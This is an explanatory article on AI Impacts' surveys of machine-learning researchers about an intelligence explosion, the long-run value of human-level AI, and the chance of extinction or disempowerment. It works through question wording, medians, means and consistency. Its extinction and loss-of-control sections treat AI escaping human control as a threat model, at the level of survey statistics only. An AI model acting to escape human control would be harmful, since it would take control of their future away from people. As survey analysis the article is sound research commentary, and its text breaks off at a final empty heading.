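# What machine-learning researchers believe about an intelligence explosion and about whether human-level AI will be good for humanity

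## The questions and the argument behind them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, making progress many times faster. Since the early 2010s, surveys have asked AI researchers whether human-level AI would set off such a loop, and whether its arrival would be good or bad for humanity in the long run. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its respondents have recently published at leading AI venues and know the technology and its history firsthand. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey, acknowledge in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that expertise in AI research is not expertise in forecasting.

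### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The argument dates from the 1960s, when the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid every human at intellectual tasks would also outdo them at designing machines. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) paraphrases Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as saying that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Good added the condition that the machine stay sufficiently controllable, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions in a note.

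Later versions start from a less remarkable machine and run roughly like this:

1. AI systems reach the level of the people who do AI research.
2. Developers put those systems to work on AI research.
3. The research produces better AI systems.
4. The better systems do the next round of research better or faster.
5. Each round takes less time than the one before, and progress accelerates.

A loop of this kind can still be slow. Suppose AI systems need 12 months to double the speed of AI research. If the next doubling takes the same amount of work, they finish it in six months and the one after in three, and the whole series takes less than two years unless some physical limit stops it. If every doubling takes twice as much work as the last, each one takes 12 months and research speed grows exponentially at a steady rate. If every doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the first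 three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and later ones take longer still. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about how quickly research gets harder, and how much experiments and chip supply limit its speed however able the researchers are.

Programs that improve themselves already exist. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025. It proposes and tests changes to itself, including some that make it better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* mentions this program but says that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

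Whether the outcome would be good or bad for people is a separate question, which the speed of the loop doesn't settle. A fast loop under firm human control might bring decades of medical progress in a few years, while a slow one might still end with people losing control over the systems that run their economies, a possibility that Good's condition leaves open.

A fast takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI within months or a few years, though *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* uses the term for the point at which machines surpass people. An intelligence explosion need not produce a fast takeoff. If the transition would take a century at today's pace, it would still take ten years at ten times that pace.

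### How the questionnaire puts it

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) replaces the loose phrase "human-level AI" with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

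This definition is demanding. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), who reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, adapted it from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which only required a machine to carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. Other things equal, the weaker definition should produce earlier forecasts.

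The argument also requires less than HLMI. A system that could do excellent AI research but could not perform surgery or wire a house would fall short of HLMI, yet it would start the loop. Part of any acceleration might therefore be over by the time HLMI arrives, and a question about only the period after HLMI would not cover that part.

Three questions deal with the intelligence explosion. The Argument question presents respondents with the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will accelerate technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents then pick one of five bands, from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%), for the chance that the argument is broadly correct. A single answer covers both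 whether the loop exists and how fast it works, so a researcher who believes in the loop but expects it to take twenty years cannot record that view. However, the word "could" makes the argument easier to agree with, since a person may grant that something could happen while doubting that it will.

For the Speed-up question, respondents estimate the chance that machine intelligence will make global technological improvement dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of HLMI and within thirty years. The question doesn't specify how machine intelligence would cause the speed-up, so it also covers one without self-improvement, which might come from cheap machine labour in every laboratory.

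For the Superiority question, respondents estimate the chance, over the same two spans, that there will be machine intelligence vastly better than humans at all professions. This is the closest the survey comes to asking about fast takeoff, but the questionnaire explains "vastly better" as vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper. A machine with human-level ability at a hundredth of the cost would therefore qualify.

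The term "intelligence explosion" has referred to different questions in this set. In 2017, Grace and colleagues used it for AI quickly becoming vastly superior to humans after HLMI, while the 2025 article by Grace and colleagues explains it through the Argument question. Readers who see a percentage for "an intelligence explosion" therefore need to know which question produced it. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each participant in 2023 saw only one of the three questions, so we can't check whether individuals answered them consistently.

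Both the Speed-up question and the Superiority question open with an instruction to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. This makes them conditional questions: they ask how likely one thing is given another, and set aside how likely that other thing is. A researcher who thinks HLMI is two centuries away can still answer 80%. Turning such an answer into an outright forecast takes a multiplication:

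chance of both = chance of HLMI × chance of an explosion, given HLMI

Someone who gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and an explosion a 30% chance of following soon after HLMI arrives, should give both about a 12% chance of happening. This figure is approximate because the 30% applies to HLMI arriving "at some point", whatever the date, and that person may consider an explosion more likely after an early HLMI than after a late one.

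The other questions have different conditions. The premise of the Argument question is that AI systems do nearly all research and development, and it does not mention HLMI. For the questions about when HLMI will arrive, respondents are asked to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so their predicted dates don't include any delay from a war or a collapse of research.

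The Value question is also conditional on HLMI. Respondents estimate how positive or negative the overall impact will be "on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100% among five outcomes. These are "extremely good" (for example, fast-growing human flourishing), good on the whole, roughly neutral, bad on the whole, and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

The question covers only the effects on humanity, not the welfare of animals or of the machines themselves, although the supplement to the 2017 report lists it under the "welfare implications of HLMI". It also does not specify speed, so a researcher who gives a high figure for "extremely bad" may fear a sudden explosion or expect a long decline.

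In separate Extinction questions, respondents estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They are not told to assume HLMI, so their answers should in principle allow for the chance that it never arrives.

### Medians, means and averaged curves

Accounts of these surveys sometimes give the median answer and sometimes the mean, and the two can differ greatly. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 20% because the 82% answer makes up most of the total. If that researcher had answered 12% instead, the mean would be 6% and the median would still be 5%.

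Real answers have this shape. For one of the Extinction questions in 2023, the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A headline could accurately use either figure. The median is the middle researcher's answer, while the mean also depends on how high the most worried researchers' answers are. On the Value question, each person's five percentages add up to 100, and so do the five means, but the five medians may not add up to 100.

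The dates for HLMI come from a different calculation. Each respondent gives three points, each a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, to these points to estimate that person's probability of HLMI by any year. They then average the curves year by year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

If five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, the average is 50% and 2047 becomes the headline year, even though two of the five think HLMI is unlikely by then. The headline year therefore does not show that researchers agree on 2047, or what share of them expect HLMI by then.

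Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and pooling them both require judgement. Averaging curves limits the effect of extreme answers. Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity", which the team entered as 100 million years in 2023. One such answer among a thousand would make a plain average of dates about 100,000 years later, but in the averaged curve it only adds one person whose probability stays near zero. The method also matters for ordinary answers. From the 2016 data, Grace and colleagues reported 45 years (2061) using the averaged curve, but 2057 where they compared medians with another survey.

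### The four rounds

Katja Grace, who has led every round, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the questions are almost entirely identical from year to year. The largest change came in 2023, when the team went from two publication venues, the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML, to six. It added a third machine-learning conference, ICLR; two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI; and a journal, JMLR.

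| Round | Fielding dates | Venues sampled | Respondents | Year given a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May – 28 June 2016 | NIPS, ICML (2015 authors) | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 12 June – 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (2021 authors) | 738 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) |
| 2023 | 5 – 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR (2022 authors) | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | The same six (2023 authors) | 2,052, of whom 1,580 analysed | 2042 |

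The team first published the date from the 2022 round as 2059. Grace and colleagues explain in the preprint that small code changes and better data cleaning then moved it to 2060. Both figures are still cited. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, which covered the 2024 round after its publication in September 2026, gives 2059. The two respondent counts for 2024 differ because the team dropped people it had invited by mistake.

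Most respondents saw only a fraction of the questions because the team assigned many of them at random to keep the survey short. The totals in the table therefore overstate how many people answered a given question. In 2023, about 300 people received each of the three explosion questions, while almost everyone received the Value question.

The pooled forecast for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five by the end of 2024. The dates depend heavily on wording, and a parallel question about occupations instead of tasks gives answers more than fifty years later. The change over time affects how to read the conditional questions. In 2016, those questions asked respondents to assume something that the pooled forecast put 45 years away, compared with 18 years by the end of 2024. Even where both rounds give the same percentage,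 respondents may have been judging quite different machines, first one based on methods nobody had yet invented and later a descendant of systems they already used.

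## How likely conference authors think an intelligence explosion is

The median conference author puts the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technological progress at 20% within two years of HLMI and at 80% within thirty. The median author also gives the argument for an intelligence explosion an "about even chance" of being broadly correct, which means 41–60% on the survey's scale. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues compared the medians from the first three rounds. The number of people who answered each question is in brackets.

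| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Speed-up within 30 years of HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Superiority within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| Superiority within 30 years of HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| Argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

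Only one median moved in those seven years: the chance of vastly superior machines within thirty years rose from 50% to 60%.

AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Neither the announcement on the group's home page nor Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) includes answers to the three questions about an intelligence explosion, so the comparison ends with 2023.

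### Premises, time windows and answer scales

The three questions differ in what respondents have to assume, in when the clock starts and in how they can answer.

| Question | Premise | Time window | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | AI systems do nearly all research and development | "Less than 5 years", with no stated starting date | One of five bands |
| Speed-up | HLMI exists at some point | Two years and thirty years from HLMI | Any percentage |
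| Superiority | HLMI exists at some point | Two years and thirty years from HLMI | Any percentage |

The five years in the Argument question are the time the speed-up takes, while the periods in the other two questions are deadlines that start when HLMI arrives. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2050, but people run most laboratories until 2060 and then hand the work over to machines. By 2064, technological progress is more than ten times faster. The argument would be correct, because the feedback loop took only four years to produce the speed-up. But the speed-up would miss the two-year deadline by more than a decade, and easily meet the thirty-year one.

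That delay is possible because HLMI only has to be feasible, and laws, habits or a shortage of chips might still keep the machines out of laboratories. Respondents have to allow for this delay when answering the Speed-up question but not the Argument question, whose premise is that the machines are already doing the work.

AI systems could also be doing most AI research before HLMI exists. The 2023 answers give this some support. The pooled forecast was an even chance that AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI. However, the order depends on the wording of the question. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median respondent expected an even chance of HLMI in 40 years, but people asked about specific jobs gave 50 years for AI researcher, a job that HLMI could do by definition.

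The argument and the Speed-up question also differ slightly in the size of the acceleration. In the argument, progress becomes "more than an order of magnitude faster". In the Speed-up question, a factor of ten is only an example of a dramatic increase, so respondents could also count a fivefold increase if they considered it dramatic.

The Superiority question covers 2 and 30 years after HLMI, but the text of the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the later deadline as 20 years. The table in the same preprint has 30, as does the 2025 journal article. AI Impacts has published the question's wording for 2016, 2022 and 2023 (the last in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), and it is "within thirty years of that point" each time. The preprint sentence with the wrong number also left out the word "vastly", which the journal article includes, and described the question as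 being about AI that can outperform humans across all professions. HLMI can do that on the day it arrives, so without "vastly" there would be almost nothing to estimate.

### Answers to the Argument question

The answers varied widely, which the median does not show. AI Impacts has published the full distributions for 2016, 2022 and 2023.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
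|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

In the supplement to their paper, Grace and colleagues give 2016 figures of 21% for "about even chance" and 26% for "quite unlikely". Each differs by one percentage point from the figure above.

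In every round, fewer than a quarter of respondents chose the middle band, where the median fell. In 2023 the three lower bands each got almost the same share, "likely" got a little less, and only "quite likely" was clearly less popular. Respondents disagreed widely, so the median does not show that they agreed the question was a toss-up.

Answers changed most between 2016 and 2022, when the share choosing "likely" rose nine points and the share choosing "quite likely" fell five. The combined share rose from 29% to 33%, then returned to 29% in 2023, but changes this small could be due to chance.

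The top three bands add up to 51% in 2016, 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. These sums are the source of a claim that a majority of AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion. In a figure caption in the preprint, Grace and colleagues write that since 2016 a majority have thought a tenfold acceleration within five years of HLMI "quite likely", "likely" or an "about even chance". The sum is correct, but it is easy to misread as a majority who think an explosion is at least as likely as not. The "about even" band starts at 41%, so the majority can include people who think the argument is probably wrong, such as someone who gives it a 42% chance of being correct. AI Impacts stated the threshold correctly in its 2022 results, which describe the 54% as giving a probability above 40%.

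The data don't show how many respondents would have said 50% or more, because the middle answer band runs from 41% to 60%. In 2023 the share was between 29%, if everyone in that band was below 50%, and 53%, if nobody was. If people in the band were spread evenly over its twenty whole numbers, eleven of which are 50 or above, the share would be about 42%. For a majority, almost nine in ten of them would have to be at 50% or above. That isn't impossible, as 50% is a popular answer and the band is labelled "about even chance", but a person at exactly 50% thinks an explosion is only as likely as not.

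In the same table, a larger majority of respondents chose "about even chance" or lower (71% in 2016, 67% in 2022 and 71% in 2023). A headline saying that seven in ten AI researchers give the argument no better than about an even chance would be equally accurate but would leave readers with the opposite impression.

It is uncertain whether a majority puts the chance above 40%. Of 299 respondents, 53% did, but the sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so the true share among people willing to answer could be anywhere from 47% to 59%. The 2022 sample was larger, but its figure of 54% still has a margin of five points, so that share could also be below half.

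If answers were spread evenly within each band, the median would be about 41% in 2016, 44% in 2022 and 43% in 2023, near the bottom of the middle band each time. If everyone's answer were at the midpoint of their band, the means in the same years would be 44%, 45% and 44%. Both rough estimates suggest that the typical respondent thinks the argument is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

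### "Could" and "will"

Respondents judged an argument that the feedback loop "could cause" technological progress to become more than ten times faster, but in the preprint's caption, progress "becomes" that much faster. A researcher who was 85% sure that such a loop is possible and 30% sure that it would happen could consistently choose "quite likely". That person would then appear in the caption among those who think a tenfold acceleration quite likely.

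The caption also counts time from HLMI, which the Argument question doesn't mention, and drops the premise that AI systems are doing nearly all research and development. Someone could accept the argument but disagree with the caption because they expect governments to keep human scientists in charge for decades after HLMI.

"Broadly correct" is also less precise than a forecast. Respondents who believe in the feedback loop but doubt the size or timing of the speedup will differ on whether the argument is still "broadly" correct.

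The Speed-up question is the better source for a forecast of what will happen after HLMI because it contains no "could". Its answers are 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. A report that 53% of researchers see at least an about-even chance of explosive progress within five years of HLMI uses a figure from a different question as if it were an answer to this one.

### Answers on speed-up and superiority

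Answers varied widely here too. In the 2016 survey reported by Grace and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the chance of a speed-up within two years at 5% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more. For vastly superior machines within two years, the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 25%.

The 2017 paper concludes from these figures that researchers see explosive progress after HLMI as "possible but improbable". It gives the two-year figures alongside this conclusion and leaves the 80% chance of a speed-up within thirty years to a table in the supplement. Most people would call an event with an 80% chance probable. Whether these respondents expected an intelligence explosion depends on whether an acceleration that begins fifteen or twenty-five years after HLMI counts as one. I. J. Good's argument suggests something much quicker. In the 2025 article, Grace and colleagues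 conclude from all three questions that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion but gave it "substantial credence".

The blogger thezvi argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that a median of 10% makes no sense for the chance that machines will be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and that the right answer is close to 100%. On this view, HLMI is already vastly better than humans when it arrives, because anything that can do literally everything better than a person, with a completely different architecture, will not be only slightly better.

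Machines reach human level at different tasks at different times. By the time they pass people at the last task, they will have been ahead at most others for years, as they already are at arithmetic and chess. A machine that meets the HLMI definition is therefore likely to be far beyond human level in most professions. But the question is about *all* professions. If the last one is surgery, and machines have only just become slightly better and cheaper than surgeons, it may take more than two years before they are vastly better at every profession. An answer of 10% is defensible on this strict reading. Many respondents may instead have pictured HLMI as a machine with roughly human ability at everything, which doesn't match the definition.

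The thirty-year answers are harder to defend, because a machine also qualifies if it is vastly cheaper than a human worker. In another part of the 2016 questionnaire, AI Impacts told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous ten years. If that trend continued after HLMI, the same computation would cost a little over half as much after two years and 1/8,000 as much after thirty. A machine that initially cost about as much as a human worker would then cost far less than one after thirty years, even if it became no more capable. Yet the median answer was only 50% in 2016 and 60% later. Respondents may have expected hardware costs to stop falling, or been thinking of jobs that need robots, energy and materials as well as computation. They may also have overlooked the mention of cost, which was in brackets, and thought only about capability.

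### Whether the answers fit together

The Speed-up answers are for two years and thirty years, while the argument is about less than five. To compare them, we need a chance for five years, and the simplest way to get one is to assume that the speed-up is equally likely to begin in each year, provided it hasn't begun already:

chance of no speed-up in two years = 1 − 0.20 = 0.80

chance of no speed-up in one year = √0.80 ≈ 0.894

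chance of a speed-up in one year ≈ 10.6%

chance of a speed-up within five years = 1 − 0.894⁵ ≈ 43%

This falls inside the 41–60% band and is close to the estimated median answer to the question about the argument, above. On this calculation, the answers to the two questions seem consistent.

At a constant 10.6% a year, the chance of a speed-up within thirty years would be more than 96%, but the median answer is 80%, which works out at only 5.2% a year. To fit both medians, the yearly chance has to fall at some point, so respondents put extra weight on the first years after HLMI. The chance of a speed-up within five years depends on when that fall happens.

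| Yearly chance of a speed-up | Chance within five years | Matching band |
|---|---|---|
| 10.6% for all five years, lower afterwards | 43% | About even chance |
| 10.6% for four years, then 4.4% | 39% | Unlikely |
| 10.6% for two years, then 4.8% | 31% | Unlikely |
| 5.2% throughout (ignores the two-year answer) | 24% | Unlikely |

The match with the "about even" band therefore holds only if the high early rate lasts for almost all of the five years. We can't tell from the medians whether it does.

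A falling yearly chance is reasonable in itself. Suppose a researcher sees a one-in-eight chance that HLMI sets off a speed-up almost at once, because only a shortage of able researchers was holding progress back. Otherwise, she thinks, the obstacles are slow to clear and the speed-up has a 5% chance of starting each year. Overall, she gives a speed-up a 21% chance within two years and 81% within thirty, almost exactly the survey's medians. If two years pass without one, she can rule out the near-immediate speed-up, which leaves a 5% chance each year. Her figure for five years is 32%, so she would answer "unlikely" to the Argument question if it meant the same thing as the Speed-up question.

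But the questions differ in meaning. Several differences make the argument easier to accept than the forecast. It is worded with "could", its premise is that machines already do the research, and its five years can begin at any time. Other differences make the forecast easier to accept, because the Speed-up question includes accelerations that don't come from a feedback loop and defines the increase less precisely. A researcher could sensibly give a 32% chance of a speed-up within five years of HLMI and a 45% chance that the argument is broadly correct, so the two sets of answers are compatible. However, the agreement between 43% and the middle band is partly luck.

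If the yearly chance stays constant for five years, the middle half of the 2016 Speed-up answers, which ran from 5% to 50% within two years, would run from 12% to 82% within five. The middle half of that year's answers to the argument question ran from about 20% to about 65%, again assuming an even spread within bands. Some researchers gave answers at the two extremes on both questions, though rather more did so on the Speed-up question, where people wrote in their own numbers.

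The Superiority answers also put extra weight on the early years, but less than the Speed-up answers do. A 10% chance within two years is 5.1% a year, and a 60% chance within thirty years is 3.0% a year. The two sets of answers are also consistent with each other. Machines vastly more capable than people at all professions would be vastly more capable scientists, which should lead to a dramatic speed-up, so the speed-up should be at least as likely as superiority of that kind. The median probability is higher for the speed-up at both deadlines, at 20% against 10% within two years and 80% against 60% within thirty.

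In a question that bears on the loop itself, the team asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with only half the research effort. The median answer was 30% less in 2016 and, as AI Impacts reported, 25% less in 2022. If every halving of effort cuts progress by 25%, and every doubling does the reverse, each doubling makes progress about 1.33 times as fast. Making it ten times as fast then takes eight doublings, or 256 times the effort. With the 2016 figure, it takes about 88 times the effort. Human institutions couldn't expand research that much in five years, but AI systems that can be copied might, if there were enough chips to run them.

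The same respondents thought hardware mattered more. They estimated that if hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, progress would have been 50% lower (2016) or 60% lower (2022). People who believe this have a reason to doubt that extra researchers alone, human or artificial, would produce a tenfold acceleration. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they concern AI rather than technology in general and the calculation extrapolates very far from an answer about halving. Grace and colleagues also found so many answers of 0% and 100% in 2023 that they suspected some respondents had misunderstood the question.

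### Medians from different people

All of these checks treat the medians as if one person held them. Even for the two halves of the Speed-up question, which the same people answered, that may be wrong. Suppose three researchers give these chances:

| Researcher | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 90% | 85 points |
| B | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| C | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
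| Median | 20% | 80% | 20 points |

The medians are 20% and 80%, as in the survey, but nobody in this group gave that pair of answers, which would mean expecting a slow start and a likely speed-up later. The two medians are 60 points apart, while the typical researcher's two answers are only 20 points apart. B and C both think that if a speed-up happens within thirty years, it will probably come in the first two. A thinks it will probably come later.

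The comparison between the Speed-up and Argument questions is even weaker for 2023, because different people answered each question. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so we can only check whether the groups' answers are compatible.

The earlier rounds are more useful here because many respondents must have answered more than one of the three questions. In 2016, 352 respondents gave about 670 sets of answers, or nearly two each, and in 2022, 738 respondents gave about 1,100. For 2016, AI Impacts calculated correlations between the answers of people who had received both questions in a pair. These can show whether people who gave high answers to one question also tended to give high answers to the other, but not whether each person's answers were consistent. The correlation could be perfect even if everyone gave a lower chance for five years than for two. Checking consistency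 would require comparing each person's own answers.

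## How good or bad conference authors expect human-level AI to be

Most conference authors think HLMI is more likely to be good for humanity than bad, but most also give at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Both findings come from the Value question, which asks each person how likely every outcome is, so one person's answers can show both hope and fear.

Only the two extreme outcomes come with an example, so respondents must decide for themselves where the other three begin and end. Someone who imagines people living in comfort while machines make every important decision could reasonably call that future good, neutral, bad or extremely bad.

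| Outcome | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% | – | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% | – | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% | – | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The 2016 results include dashes because Grace and colleagues' 2025 article repeats that year's medians only for the two extremes. The table stops at 2023 because Portfolio's account of the 2024 round covers the Extinction questions but not this one.

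In each round, the average respondent gave the two good outcomes a higher combined probability than the two bad ones: 57% against 23% in 2016, 50% against 31% in 2022, and 52% against 27% in 2023.

The mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome rose from 9% to 14% in 2022 and fell back to 9% in 2023. The question drew 559 answers in the first of those years and 2,704 in the second, so a five-point fall is too large to be chance. The median stayed at 5%, so the change came from the more worried half of respondents. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

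The median probability given to an "extremely good" outcome fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that researchers had become somewhat less optimistic. The mean fell by only three percentage points. When most people answer in round numbers, a median can halve because a modest number of people near the middle lowered their answers. Researchers probably did become less optimistic, but saying that their optimism halved would greatly exaggerate the change.

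### The spread of answers in 2023

In 2023, 68% of respondents, whom Grace and colleagues call net optimists, gave the two good outcomes more total probability than the two bad ones. But 64% of all respondents gave some chance to both an extremely good outcome, such as human flourishing, and an extremely bad one, such as extinction.

The published figures for "extremely bad" are that 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, 38% at least 10%, and about one in ten at least 25%. Subtracting each share from the one before gives the spread:

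| Chance given to an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 42% |
| 5% to under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to under 25% | about 28% |
| 25% or more | about 10% |

The most worried tenth of respondents have a large effect on the mean. Each of them answered 25% or more, so together they contribute at least 2.5 of its 9 percentage points. They contribute at most about 5.2, because the people who answered between 5% and 25% account for at least 3.8.

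Even among net optimists, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This group makes up about 33% of all respondents. Since 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, more than half of those who did so were net optimists. Among everyone else, including those who rated good and bad outcomes equally likely, the share who gave it at least 5% works out at about 78%. Of those who considered bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

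In their preprint, Grace and colleagues conclude from this variety of answers that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that a catastrophe is either certain or implausible. That is a fair reading, since researchers who knew of such evidence should agree more closely. But we can't tell from the variety whether the evidence is missing or most researchers have never looked into the question.

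Seniority made little difference, according to AI Impacts. Among authors with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. But the share fell with time in the field, from 54% of those with five or more years to 51% with ten or more and 48% with twenty or more.

### How an optimist can give catastrophe a 10% chance

Suppose a respondent called Mira expects HLMI to cure most diseases and make people much richer. She also thinks that nobody yet knows how to keep control of machines far more capable than their makers. She divides her 100% like this:

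| Outcome | Mira's answer |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 35% |
| On balance good | 35% |
| More or less neutral | 10% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 10% |

Mira gives good outcomes a 70% chance and bad ones 20%, so she is optimistic on balance. She is also among the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. A journalist could accurately count her among the majority who expect AI to be good for humanity or among the many researchers who see a serious risk of extinction.

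The label "net optimist" depends only on probabilities, and ignores how good or bad each outcome would be. If Mira scores the outcomes at +100, +20, 0, −20 and −100, her expected score is:

0.35 × 100 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.10 × 0 − 0.10 × 20 − 0.10 × 100 = +30

But she may think that extinction would be much worse than flourishing would be good, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. If she scores extinction at −1,000, her expected score falls to −60 with the same probabilities. Her expected score would be zero if she scored extinction at −400, so someone with Mira's probabilities should consider HLMI a bad bet if extinction is more than four times as bad as flourishing is good, and a good bet otherwise.

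Respondents weren't asked for scores of this kind, so the 68% doesn't show how many researchers think HLMI is worth the risk.

### The Extinction questions

AI Impacts added the Extinction questions in 2022 to find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad". Each participant who gets an Extinction question sees only one version.

The general version asks for the chance that "future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment. In the loss-of-control version, the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version, new in 2023, is the general one with the words "within the next 100 years" at the end. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives these results:

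| Version | Round | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who is sure that people will survive, but sees a 50% chance that they will permanently lose all control over their future, could answer 50%. Reporting the mean as "a 16% chance of human extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

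In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the general version, 51% on the loss-of-control version and 41% on the 100-year version. One sentence in the 2025 article by Grace and colleagues describes these as the shares who gave *more* than 10%, but the abstract has "at least". The abstract must be correct, because the median on the loss-of-control version was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% had answered above 10%.

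Respondents gave higher answers to the loss-of-control version than to the general version. This is inconsistent, because a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of AI catastrophe and can't be more likely than all kinds together. In 2022, AI Impacts offered two explanations. The difference could be due to chance, since different people answered each version. It could also come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture. Losing control of a powerful machine is easier to picture than extinction caused by unspecified "AI advances".

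The 4.8-point difference in 2022 could reasonably be due to chance, since a difference that large would come up about one time in twelve if the two versions really had the same average. In 2023 the difference was 3.2 points, but the groups were several times larger, so chance would produce it less than one time in a hundred. The wording itself seems to raise the answers, although some respondents may have had a logical reason to answer the two versions differently. A person who blames human failure for a disaster might not count it as something that "AI advances" caused.

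The mean for the 100-year version of the question was 1.8 percentage points lower than for the general version. A lower mean is expected, because a deadline can only reduce the probability, but a difference this small could be chance. Taken at face value, the two means imply that respondents place almost nine-tenths of the risk within the next century.

### The 2024 answers

For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% on the general version. Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered, and their mean was 18.2%. 51% gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. The Czech technology site Smartmania also gives a mean of 18% and a median of 10% in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

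The median on the general version doubled in a little over a year, but the 2023 figures suggest a much smaller change in opinion. That year, at least half of respondents answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, so hardly anyone can have answered in between. The median was 5%, but it would have been 10% if about four in every hundred respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%.

The mean is a better measure of the change, and on the general version it rose by about two points. Weighting the three 2023 versions by number of answers gives a pooled mean of 16.6%, with 47% of people answering 10% or more. In 2024, the pooled mean was 18.2%, and 51% answered 10% or more. If the 2024 answers were as widely spread as those of 2023, this rise in the pooled mean is close to the largest that chance could produce. Researchers probably became slightly more worried between October 2023 and December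 2024.

### Why extinction seems more likely than an "extremely bad" outcome

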